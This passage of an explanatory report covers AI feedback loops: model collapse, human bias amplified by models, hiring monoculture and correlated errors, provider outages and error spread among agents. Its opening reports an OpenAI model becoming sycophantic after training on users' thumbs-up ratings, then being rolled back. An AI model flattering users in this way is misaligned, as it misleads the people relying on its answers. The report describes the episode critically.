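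The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI took about three days to notice the fault and less than two more to remove it. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the metrics look good, and to announce even subtle updates.

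This is OpenAI's own account, and it gives no figures for how much sycophancy increased. OpenAI also did not report retraining the model with each change removed in turn, which would have shown how much the thumbs-up reward contributed. The feedback loop ran only once, because OpenAI rolled the model back before another round of training. Users in the A/B test liked the more agreeable model, so their ratings would probably have made the next one more agreeable still.

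#### Different audiences for different models

If different groups of people choose different chatbots, their feedback could make the chatbots diverge. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) draw on an earlier experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. They then trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback, with one model in each pair learning from an audience of 90% Democrats and the other from an audience of 90% Republicans.

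On 160 new survey questions that divide the parties, the two copies chose different answers 12% to 41% of the time, depending on the model family. The differences followed party lines on average in every run. In a smaller experiment, the copies differed on 31.9% of questions when each learned only from its own audience, but on 3.8% when both learned from the mixed feedback of the general population.

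Törnberg and colleagues chose the 90/10 split as a stress test, and it is much stronger than any known sorting among real users. They also had to simulate the last part of the loop, in which the models' new political leanings attract still more one-sided audiences. A company could prevent the divergence by pooling or balancing user feedback.

### Models that learn from other models' text

Chatbots' answers end up on web pages, which developers collect to train new models. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that when each model is trained on the previous model's output, the models get worse with each generation, a process known as *model collapse*.

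Rare words and other rare features of text can disappear when language models learn from the output of earlier models. Suppose that one sentence in 1,000 contains a certain dialect word, and that each new model learns from 1,000 sentences written by the last. The sample has a 37% chance of not containing the word. If the word is missing, a model that can only reproduce what it has seen will never use it, and neither will its successors.

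Common features drift as well. Suppose each model estimates a single average, such as average sentence length, and the expected squared error of an estimate from one batch of human text is 1. If each model learns only from a new batch written by its predecessor, the sampling errors accumulate, and the expected squared error after *t* generations is *t*. If developers keep all the old text and add each new batch to it, the *t*-th batch makes up 1/*t* of the data and adds only 1/*t*² to the error. The total error is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds 1.65.

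| Generation | Only text from the last model | 1% new human text in each batch | All earlier text kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 43.5 | 1.63 |
| Limit | none | about 50 | about 1.64 |

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues made essentially this argument in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), replying to a 2023 preprint by Shumailov and colleagues. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) summarises the argument as saying that retaining real data alongside the accumulating synthetic data can keep the error bounded. The survey *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also concludes that collapse is inevitable when models learn only from synthetic data, and that accumulating real data can mitigate it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that even 1% real data makes a qualitative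 difference to the outcome. In the simple model above, 1% does set a limit, although a rather high one.

Whether accumulation prevents collapse depends partly on how collapse is defined. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if its error is significantly larger than the same amount of natural data would have produced. In the example, a hundred batches of human text would reduce the error to 0.01, while one human batch and 99 synthetic ones leave it at 1.63. The error has stopped growing, but the synthetic text has not reduced it.

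A runaway collapse from training on model output seems unlikely to happen by accident, since a developer would have to throw away its older human text. Synthetic data can be useful. Developers often train small "student" models on the output of larger ones, and a person or program can check the synthetic text before training. The risk is greater for subjects that are newer than the archives, where most of the available text may already come from models. An average score can hide the loss of a particular ability, so *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse* breaks a test of school mathematics into separate skills and estimates which ones a model has mastered before and after training on synthetic data.

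### People who learn from a model's judgements

A model can also change the people whose later decisions become its training data. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested this in experiments with 1,401 participants. In the main one, people saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether they were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad. The experiment had three stages:

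1. Fifty people judged 100 sets each and answered "more sad" 53% of the time.
2. An image-recognition model trained on those 5,000 answers said "more sad" for 65% of new sets.
3. Fifty other people made 300 judgements each. After every one they saw the model's answer and could change their own.

The model amplified the bias because people's answers were noisy. When a picture gives little indication of which answer people will choose, the best guess is the more common answer. The researchers confirmed this by training the model on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad". The model then answered "more sad" every time. When trained on accurate labels with the same 3-point bias, it reproduced the bias without amplifying it.

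In the third stage, what mattered was people's own answer to each new set, before they saw the model's. The share of "more sad" answers rose from 50.7% in the first of six blocks to 61.4% in the last. To separate the effect of the model's answers from that of the label "AI", Glickman and Sharot repeated this stage with other groups:

| Source of the answers shown | What participants believed | "More sad", first block | "More sad", last block |
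|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| AI | Another person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| People | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| People | Another person | No significant change | No significant change |

Both the model's greater bias and people's readiness to learn from something called AI seem to have contributed. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what share of dots was moving to the right. An algorithm that exaggerated the share made their estimates more biased, while an accurate one reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The two algorithms had equally strong effects, but participants thought the biased one had influenced them less than the accurate one.

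The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When asked for pictures of a financial manager, it produced white men 85% of the time. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. They picked the white man 32.4% of the time before seeing some of these pictures and 38.2% of the time afterward. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such rise.

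These experiments show that a bias can pass from people to a model and then, in a stronger form, to other people. They did not complete the loop, because nobody retrained the model on the third stage's answers. They also don't show how long the effect lasts.

#### Replications and field evidence

Later experiments support the idea that bias can pass from models to people. Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, asked 782 people for their first impressions of strangers' faces, with and without what they presented as AI advice. Advice that followed gender stereotypes made people's impressions more stereotyped. Their initial bias reversed when the advice contradicted the stereotypes, but they took up this advice less readily.

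People can keep a bias they acquired from an AI system after they stop using it, at least for a short time. Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute found in earlier work that people who classified medical samples with help from a biased AI system kept making its errors after the help stopped. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three new experiments in which participants classified 60 samples of a fictitious disease with such a system and then 25 alone. Warning them that AI makes mistakes reduced the bias they acquired, but warned participants with AI help still made more errors than people who had worked without it throughout.

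According to *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026), people who worked with a moderately biased hiring model mirrored its racial preferences almost exactly. The paper describes how biased decisions would then produce outcomes that enter the next model's training data, completing the loop. That last step is plausible, but the experiments did not measure it. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) reports that earlier findings are mixed on whether a model's bias passes into text that people write with it.

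*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked for the effect outside the laboratory, on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. It compared the crowd's forecasts on 179 questions shortly before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 with those from February 2023 onwards. The crowd had moved towards the forecasts that language models give, but also towards what eventually happened. After allowing for the movement towards actual outcomes, the crowd moved only about 0.2 points towards the models' forecast for every 10 points by which it differed from the crowd's own, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

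The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect that small, and its data are also compatible with an effect three times as large. Metaculus forecasters were considerably more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to the models. For many of the questions, the comparison covers only the first few months after ChatGPT's release. People who know less about a subject and ask a chatbot about it every day may be easier to influence.

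## One model used in many places: shared errors

Suppose ten employers each reject half of their applicants. If they decide independently, someone who applies to all ten has about a one in a thousand chance of being rejected by all of them (0.5¹⁰ = 1/1,024). If they all use one model that scores an applicant the same way every time, that chance is one in two. Each employer's rejection rate is 50% in both cases, so testing the model at one company would not reveal the difference.

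*Monoculture* occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models that make similar errors. A single shared model is an extreme form of this. Errors are *correlated* when different systems make them on the same cases more often than they would by chance. *Systemic exclusion* occurs when every decision-maker in a field rejects the same person. A supplier's outage affects all the organisations that rely on it, but correlated errors can do harm even while every system is running normally.

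Most of the research is about hiring, where a few companies sell screening software to many employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2023, over 60% of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies, used algorithms from a single vendor, HireVue.

### Agreement on merit and agreement in error

Employers may all reject someone because that person is unsuitable for the work. Suppose ten employers consider the same applicants, half of them strong and half weak, and each employer independently rejects 20% of the strong ones and 80% of the weak ones. Each employer rejects half of the applicants overall, but 5.4% are rejected by all ten, about 55 times as many as if each decision were a coin toss. Nearly all of these people are weak applicants, and they are rejected everywhere because each employer can roughly tell who is suitable, not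 because the employers share errors.

A high rate of systemic exclusion shows that decisions agree, but not that they are wrong. To find correlated errors, researchers need to know which applicants employers should have accepted, and hiring data rarely include that.

### How a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse hires

Monoculture can also harm employers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm can use its own private ranking or an algorithm's ranking, which is the same for both firms.

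Here is a small example with three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. Both kinds of ranking are noisy versions of the true order, and each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor (statisticians call this the Mallows model). With a factor of 0.5 for the private rankings and 0.46 for the algorithm, a private ranking puts the best candidate first 57.1% of the time and the algorithm does so 59.8% of the time. The average value of a firm's hire is then:

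| | Other firm uses its own ranking | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses its own ranking** | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| **Firm uses the algorithm** | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each gets 1.236 on average, less than the 1.241 each would get if both kept their own private rankings. If the shared list puts the best candidate last, both firms miss that person. With private rankings, the firm that chooses second may still spot a candidate whom the first firm undervalued. The best candidate goes unhired 12.7% of the time under the shared algorithm and 11.6% under private rankings.

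Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, for any accuracy of the private rankings, some more accurate algorithm will produce this trap, provided that two conditions hold:

- **Preference for the first position:** when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is better on average than the second candidate on the same list.
- **Preference for weaker competition:** the firm that chooses second does better on average if the other firm used a less accurate ranking, which more often leaves good candidates behind.

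These conditions always hold in the Mallows model, but not in every model of noisy ranking. In the Plackett–Luce model, another standard one, it makes no difference whether equally accurate rankings are shared or independent. In one simulation with 15 candidates and a different kind of noise, the firm choosing second did better with the shared ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own.

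The proof also assumes that the private rankings err independently. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, consider this implausible because hiring managers at different firms tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a non-native accent. If private rankings already share such errors, firms lose less independence by switching to a shared model.

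In the example above, the trap exists only if the algorithm finds the best candidate between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range, a firm whose competitor uses the algorithm does better with its own ranking, and above it the firms gain from sharing. The loss can also be small. Kleinberg and Raghavan give one case in which the firms lose about 4%, and another, with three firms, in which the average value of a hire falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. Their theorem shows that an algorithm can be better for each user and worse for all of them together, but it gives little reason to expect large losses in a typical labour market.

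### How often models make the same mistakes

Employers that buy from different vendors may still share errors if the vendors' models have something in common. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) was an early test of this. It divided the rate at which every system failed the same person by the rate that independent failures would produce. A ratio of 1 means no excess shared failures, while the ten employers with one shared model would have a ratio of 512. On three datasets from fairness research, systems that shared training data reliably had higher ratios.

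Sharing a foundation model, a general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects. Systems failed the same people more often when developers trained only a small final layer on top of the shared model than when they adjusted the model itself. These experiments used the image model CLIP and the language model RoBERTa, which are much less capable than current models.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison on a much larger scale. Two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of questions, so overall agreement is a poor measure of whether they make the same errors. The study therefore looked only at questions both models in a pair got wrong. On one public leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. Pairs of models picked the same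 wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

When two models both answered wrongly, they were more likely to choose the same wrong answer if they came from the same company or shared an architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often in their errors, even after the researchers controlled for these similarities. One likely reason is that accurate models no longer make careless mistakes on easy questions, so their remaining errors may fall mostly on questions with one especially tempting wrong option. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong options alike. Some of the agreement may also not be error, because two models that both give the true answer count as making the same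 mistake if the answer key is wrong. The finding still means that buying the best model from each of several companies provides less protection than the number of companies suggests.

Correlated errors also affect tests in which one model grades another, because the grader marks a mistake as correct if it would have made the same one. Kim and colleagues found that graders overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, particularly models from their own company.

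Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probability of a "yes" on 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise", because their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

But this correlation exaggerates how much the models have in common. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", so both models' errors subtract the same number. If two forecasters knew nothing and independently guessed around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, on questions where "yes" and "no" were equally common, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.86. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes" on average, by 7 to 14 percentage points. This bias is a better sign of a shared weakness, and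 averaging the models' forecasts would not remove it.

### Who is rejected everywhere

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real résumés and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of 60 applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interview. When each firm instead used a language model drawn at random from a pool of 20, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were probably a poor fit for the job.

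*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) examined which stage of training makes models agree. The researchers tested the *base* and *post-trained* versions of ten open-weight models from different companies. The base version has only learned to predict text, and the post-trained version was trained further to follow instructions and give better answers. Each model saw a job vacancy and two realistic applicant profiles and chose one person to call back. The researchers varied the name and graduation date on one profile to signal race, gender and age, and ran every comparison 20 times. They counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time.

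Post-training raised systemic exclusion from 5.6% to 17.3%. If each model chose between the two profiles at random, they would exclude about 1%. But if all ten models always identified the better applicant, they would exclude half of the profiles, since one person in each pair must lose. Exclusion can therefore rise when decisions improve.

Bone and colleagues studied how models choose job applicants for callbacks, and separated shared demographic bias from other agreement between the models. Post-training raised the average correlation between two models' demographic biases by 0.092. It raised the correlation between their callback rates, averaged across race, gender and age, by 0.377. The researchers attribute most of the second increase to the models becoming better at judging skills and experience. How well an applicant's job titles, degree and skills matched the vacancy explained 9.3%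 of the variation in callbacks for base models and 16.5% for post-trained ones.

This interpretation is plausible, but most of the variation remains unexplained, and nobody knows which applicants would have done the job better. Some of the extra agreement could come from a shared misconception about what makes a good employee.

The evidence of shared bias is clearest for age. Post-training made eight of the ten models less favourable to older applicants. Post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones. All ten models were small enough to run on a single processor, and the profiles were lists of attributes, so results may differ for larger commercial models or full résumés.

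#### Real applicants and one vendor

The best evidence from actual use comes from Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, who studied 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers. The applications came from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games. To build a model for a role, pymetrics compared the game results of at least 50 current employees in that role with those of random people in its database. The model then either recommended an applicant or did not. The researchers counted applicants who were not recommended as rejected, although employers could still interview them.

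Among people who applied for four positions, 10% received no recommendations. If the decisions had been independent, about 3% would have received none, given the average rejection rate of 41.8%. Among people who applied for exactly ten positions, 4% received none, compared with less than 0.1% expected under independence, but this group had only 522 people, so the 4% represents about 20 people.

Employers rarely used exactly the same model for the same applicant. More often, their decisions were linked because pymetrics stored an applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days. One poor session could therefore count against an applicant at several companies, even if each company had its own model.

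The researchers compared these results with an earlier experiment, in which Patrick Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The pattern of rejections matched what independent decisions would produce, which the researchers see as a sign that the excess in the pymetrics data comes from centralised screening. However, Kline's team had designed the fictitious applicants to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Even employers that agreed perfectly about merit would therefore have had little reason to reject the same fictitious applicants. The pymetrics data also do not include how well applicants would have done the work, so they cannot show how much of the excess was error.

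Pooling results across employers also hid racial differences, which a vendor that tests only its overall average would miss. US guidelines treat a group's selection rate as a possible sign of discrimination if it is below four-fifths of the rate for the most selected group. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, well above that threshold. But in 10.6% of individual positions, the rate for black applicants was significantly below the threshold, and 30.7% of black applicants had applied to at least one of these positions.

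### The case against the standard objections

Hedden and Raghavan (a co-author of the 2021 theorem) argue that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose. Their main reply to the exclusion objection is that the number of jobs does not depend on how firms choose. The ten employers described earlier apply a fixed cutoff, but a firm with a vacancy will usually move down its list until someone fills it. If the first firm hires the top candidate on a shared list, the second hires the runner-up. With three candidates and two jobs, one person is left out whether or not the firms share a ranking. If all rankings are equally likely, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of being left out in either case.

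Groups can fare better or worse under monoculture than under a mixture of algorithms. If every available algorithm puts some group at the bottom, a shared algorithm will shut one group out, while a mixture might not. If no algorithm puts a whole group at the bottom, a shared one cannot shut out a whole group, but an unlucky combination of different algorithms could.

The exclusion figures (Kim and colleagues' 20%, Bone and colleagues' 17.3% and the pymetrics figures) count screening decisions, with no limit on the number of jobs, so they don't show that more people end up unemployed. Kim and colleagues ran a second simulation in which 30 firms each hired one person from a pool of 60 applicants. When all the firms used the same model, the people who were hired got jobs at firms they liked better, because successful applicants received many offers and could choose.

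Hedden and Raghavan's reply mostly assumes that every candidate is available to every firm, so it is weaker for real applicants, who apply to a limited number of jobs. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues had pymetrics score 939 applicants on 495 models and found that at least 52 models recommended each person. But applicants would need to apply to 25 positions of the kind that similar people applied for to bring their chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. Even if total unemployment stays the same, some people may search for much longer, and long unemployment is itself harmful.

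A fixed number of jobs can also be distributed unfairly. The age bias that Bone and colleagues measured would move jobs from older to younger people without changing the total. Hedden and Raghavan are right that we cannot tell from theory alone whether monoculture hurts a particular group, but measurements of the models in use can help.

In many uses of AI, the number of good outcomes is not fixed. If a model misses a tumour, a second hospital using the same model will probably miss it too, and neither error gives another patient a correct diagnosis. In such cases, the calculation for ten identical decisions applies without the correction for vacancies. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work.

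Hedden and Raghavan consider lost exploration perhaps the most compelling objection to shared systems. If a shared platform ranks a good candidate low after a few unlucky results, recruiters at every employer using it stop seeing that person, and the platform never receives the evidence needed to correct the ranking. Separate systems start with different information, so one may still recommend a candidate the others rank low. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations of repeated hiring, separate systems made better choices over time than an equally accurate shared one.

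### Remedies and their costs

In the simulations by Kim and colleagues, systemic exclusion was much lower when firms used different language models than when all used the same one. But firms made the best hires when each used a recent model, even though recent models made more similar errors than models drawn at random from the pool. An employer that picks a weaker model for variety may therefore lose more in accuracy than the market gains from diversity. Bone and colleagues suggest that firms use their own data for post-training instead of common public datasets, but they did not test the downsides of doing so.

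Hedden and Raghavan propose combining algorithms into an *ensemble*, such as a shared score that averages the scores of many algorithms. In their simulations, which assume independent errors, an ensemble selected better candidates than separate algorithms or an ordinary shared one. In Kim and colleagues' résumé ratings, however, the errors of two typical models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Averaging ten models with that correlation removes only about 31% of the error variance, compared with 90% if the errors were independent. The true overlap may be smaller, because the researchers measured errors against human ratings, and a mistake in a human rating affects both models' measured errors. An ensemble also gives every employer the same list, so the remaining errors affect the same people everywhere.

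Kathleen Creel, a co-author of the 2022 study and the pymetrics study, favours some randomness in each firm's screening. Suppose a shared model recommends 500 of 1,000 applicants, and each employer replaces 25 of them with people drawn at random from the other 500. Someone the model rejects then has a 40% chance of being considered by at least one of ten employers. If 60% of recommended applicants are suitable and 30% of the rest are, each employer considers 292.5 suitable people on average instead of 300, a loss of 2.5%. The actual loss depends on how accurate the model is near its cutoff, which none of these studies measured. Random selection would also produce some evidence about people whom no employer would otherwise try.

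Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask whether a vendor could use one dataset to train an accurate model for each client without all the models failing the same person. The answer depends on where the errors come from. Training usually involves random choices, such as the model's starting numbers. If only some of these choices lead to a mistake about a particular person, retraining with new ones can help.

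Retraining does not help if the data contain nothing about people like that person. If a qualified group makes up one in 1,000 people, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of missing it entirely, and every model trained on that sample may then reject the whole group. With a sample of 5,000, the chance falls to 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, every training method needs this extra data. A vendor that cannot collect more can train each model on a separate part of what it has, but each model then learns from fewer examples and will often be less accurate.

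To choose among these remedies, someone has to measure how much errors overlap, which can't be done by testing one model. Leaderboards already have the data for general knowledge questions because they put the same questions to many models, and Kim and colleagues urge leaderboard operators to publish the correlations. Overlap is harder to measure in hiring because no firm sees its competitors' decisions, so Bone and colleagues want regulators to run standardised audits that compare biases across firms.

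## Failures that spread through shared suppliers and connected agents

Some failures spread because one system depends on another, though unconnected models can also make the same mistake. If an insurer's claims desk runs on a rented model, an outage at the supplier stops the desk as well. If the model keeps running but misreads a policy, the desk may refuse valid claims, and a payments system may then act on those refusals. An outage is usually obvious within minutes, but a wrong answer may pass through several systems before anyone notices, because the systems that receive it may be unable to distinguish it from a right one.

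### Why backups fail together

A company can guard against outages by signing up with two AI providers and switching when one fails. If each provider is down 1% of the time and their outages are independent, both are down at once 0.01% of the time (0.01 × 0.01), or about 53 minutes a year.

*Common-cause failure* is the simultaneous failure of several components because of something they share, such as a data centre, a network supplier or a piece of software. Suppose two providers are each down 1% of the time, and a tenth of each provider's downtime has a cause that takes down both. Shared causes then take both down 0.1% of the time, and the other outages overlap by chance a further 0.008% of the time. The total is about 0.11%, or 11 times the 0.01% expected if all outages were independent.

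| Providers a customer can switch between | All down, if outages are independent | All down, if a tenth of downtime is shared |
|---|---|---|
| One | 88 hours a year | 88 hours a year |
| Two | 53 minutes | 9.5 hours |
| Three | 32 seconds | 8.8 hours |

Adding a third provider nearly eliminates simultaneous outages if outages are independent, but it prevents only about 40 minutes of downtime a year if all three providers share a tenth of their downtime. The customer would do better to find a second provider with different suppliers, but that requires knowing who the suppliers are.

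#### Load shifting

An outage at one service can also cause outages at its rivals, because people and programs switch to them and add to their load. Two equal services can cover for each other only if each normally runs at half its capacity or less. With three, the limit is two-thirds.

Automatic retries add to the load. Suppose a service can answer 100 requests a second and normally receives 60. If an equally busy rival fails and its users switch to the service, requests rise to 120. In the first second, 20 requests fail. The programs that sent them try again in the next second, along with 120 new requests, so 40 fail in that second and 60 in the one after. After a minute, 1,200 requests are waiting. If the rival recovers and demand drops to 60, the service still needs 30 seconds to catch up.

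This example assumes that a failed request uses no capacity. If the service does some work on requests that then fail, it answers fewer than 100 a second as the queue grows. It may then stay overloaded after demand returns to normal, until an engineer blocks some of the traffic.

Some evidence suggests that users of AI services do switch in this way. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* describes an earlier morning when ChatGPT and Claude were both down and a surge of requests put Perplexity, an AI search service, over capacity. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI ChatGPT Down?* reports more activity at rival services during a ChatGPT outage in June 2026. Neither article gives the number of users who moved.

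### The outages of 3 September 2026

On the morning of 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT began to fail within 80 minutes of each other. The times below are in Pacific Time and come from the companies' status pages and statements, as reported in ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

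| Service | Start | End | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 6:23 | 9:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok (SpaceXAI) | 6:30 | about 10:05 | An outage at its Memphis data centre, with no reason given |
| ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI) | 7:43 | 9:15 or 9:55, depending on the report | A routing error, fixed at 8:17; a second period of errors followed, with no reason given |

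Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated that all three services were affected at once for 93 minutes. That matches the time from the start of OpenAI's errors to Claude's recovery, so Ticong seems to have counted OpenAI's two periods of errors as one. Some users also complained about Google's Gemini, but CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* found no Gemini incident in Google Cloud's service history for that day.

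Nobody has confirmed a common cause, though the strongest reason to suspect one involves Claude and Grok. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, apologised to unnamed "impacted compute partners". Anthropic had announced earlier in the year that it would use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, one of SpaceXAI's data centres in Memphis. However, Anthropic also rents capacity from other suppliers and has not said whether the Memphis outage affected Claude.

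ChatGPT's trouble began more than an hour later. Some people suggested on X that users switching from Claude and Grok had overloaded it, which would be a case of load shifting. OpenAI did not mention a surge in its explanation. A surge can expose a weakness in routing, so the two explanations are compatible, but there is no public evidence of a surge. The obvious shared suppliers also seem to have been working. According to ITPro, Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud downtime that day, and the network company Cloudflare said its services were working normally.

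These services fail often, which makes coincidence more plausible. Ookla, which measures internet performance, counts problems that users report to its Downdetector website. It calls a day highly disrupted if a service receives more than ten times its median number of daily reports. The IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Ookla* reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had a combined 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for 7, Copilot for 3 and ChatGPT for 2.

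At that rate, Claude has a failure on more than two days in five, so it will often fail on the same day as a competitor by chance. The timing is harder to attribute to chance, because a failure that begins at a random minute has only about a 1% chance of starting within seven minutes of another. The true chance is somewhat higher, since failures cluster in busy hours and people notice coincidences after the event. The timing is therefore moderate evidence of a link between Claude and Grok, but it provides little evidence about ChatGPT.

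Ookla's figures also probably overstate how much reliability fell, because the same fault produces more reports when a service has more users. Claude was growing quickly, and its average daily reports tripled between February and March 2026. Ookla measured disrupted days against a median that includes quieter months, so some of the increase would have occurred even if the service had stayed just as reliable for each user.

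The cause made little difference that morning to customers who relied on switching providers. Ticong points out that software tied to one provider's interface can't switch automatically unless someone has set it up to do so. She recommends temporarily removing the main model from a workflow to see whether staff can finish the task with the backup. This test would reveal missing passwords and incompatible software, but not a supplier that both providers share. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that customers can't assess that risk when providers don't explain what caused their outages.

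### The Amazon failure of October 2025

A failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, is much better documented. It began in Virginia at 11:48 pm Pacific Time on 19 October 2025 and disrupted services including Snapchat, Fortnite and the payment app Venmo. Downdetector received more than 315,000 reports from US users. The fault was in conventional automation software, not AI, but AI services run on the same kind of infrastructure.

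AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the cascade, a chain in which one component's failure causes others that depend on it to fail:

1. **A directory entry disappeared.** Computers find DynamoDB, a database service, by looking up its name in a directory. Three independent copies of a program keep the entry up to date. One copy was running late and overwrote a new entry with an old one. Another then deleted the old entry because it was out of date, which left no addresses at all.
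2. **Amazon could not start new virtual machines.** The system that manages its physical servers needed DynamoDB for regular checks. Machines that were already running kept going, but the manager gradually lost its hold on the servers where new ones would have started.
3. **The recovery overloaded the manager.** Engineers restored the directory at 2:25 am. The manager then tried to re-establish contact with so many servers that its attempts expired before it could finish them, and it put them back in the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". Engineers had no established procedure for it, and ended it by limiting new work and restarting machines.
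4. **A safety check removed working equipment.** New virtual machines started before their network settings arrived. Automatic health checks failed as a result, and took healthy capacity out of service. Engineers turned off the automatic removal at 9:36 am.

AWS says the event ended at 2:20 pm, although some database clusters took until the next day to recover. The event lasted 14 and a half hours by that count, and nearly 12 of them came after engineers had repaired the original fault. So the repair time in the formula for harm before correction can be much shorter than the time people suffer a fault's effects.

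Two of the components involved were meant to make the service more reliable. Amazon ran three copies of the directory program so that updates would continue if one failed, but an interaction between two of them caused the fault. The health checks were supposed to protect customers from broken machines. Customers of the data-analysis service Redshift in every region also lost one way of logging in for about an hour and a half, because Redshift's software called a service in Virginia.

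AWS's customer support site failed for a different reason. The site moved to another region as planned, and its designers had arranged for it to bypass an account-checking system if that system stopped responding. During the outage, the account-checking system kept responding but gave invalid answers, which the bypass did not cover, and the site locked out legitimate customers.

### How errors build up and spread

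Wrong output is a particular concern with AI *agents*, language models set up to plan a task, use tools such as a web browser or code editor, look at the result, and repeat. Developers often connect several agents, so that one agent's output becomes another's input.

Small error rates build up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 50 steps without an error about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605). To raise that to 90%, it would need to get each step right 99.8% of the time. If the agent stays at 99% but catches and repairs half of its errors, it succeeds 78% of the time. If it catches and repairs nine in ten, it succeeds 95% of the time.

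The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that any uncorrected error ruins the task. How realistic these assumptions are depends on the task. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, contrasts software engineering, where errors tend to come to light quickly, with long-range planning, where early mistakes affect every later step and there may be no way to check the plan in the meantime.

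When agents pass work to one another, the spread of an error depends on *R*, the average number of further agents that accept it from each agent that already has. Epidemiologists use the same measure for infections. If each agent reports to four others, and each of them accepts a false statement 20% of the time, *R* is 0.8. One error then reaches an average of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 agents, including the first, before it stops spreading. If they accept it 30% of the time, *R* is 1.2, and the average number of agents reached grows with every round until the error runs out of new agents. After 20 rounds it would be about 225.

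This makes testing difficult. Even when *R* is 1.2, about 60% of single errors die out by themselves because the first few agents happen not to pass them on. A developer who plants three errors in such a network has about a one-in-five chance of seeing all three disappear, and could wrongly conclude that errors do not spread.

### Predicting propagation with REPA

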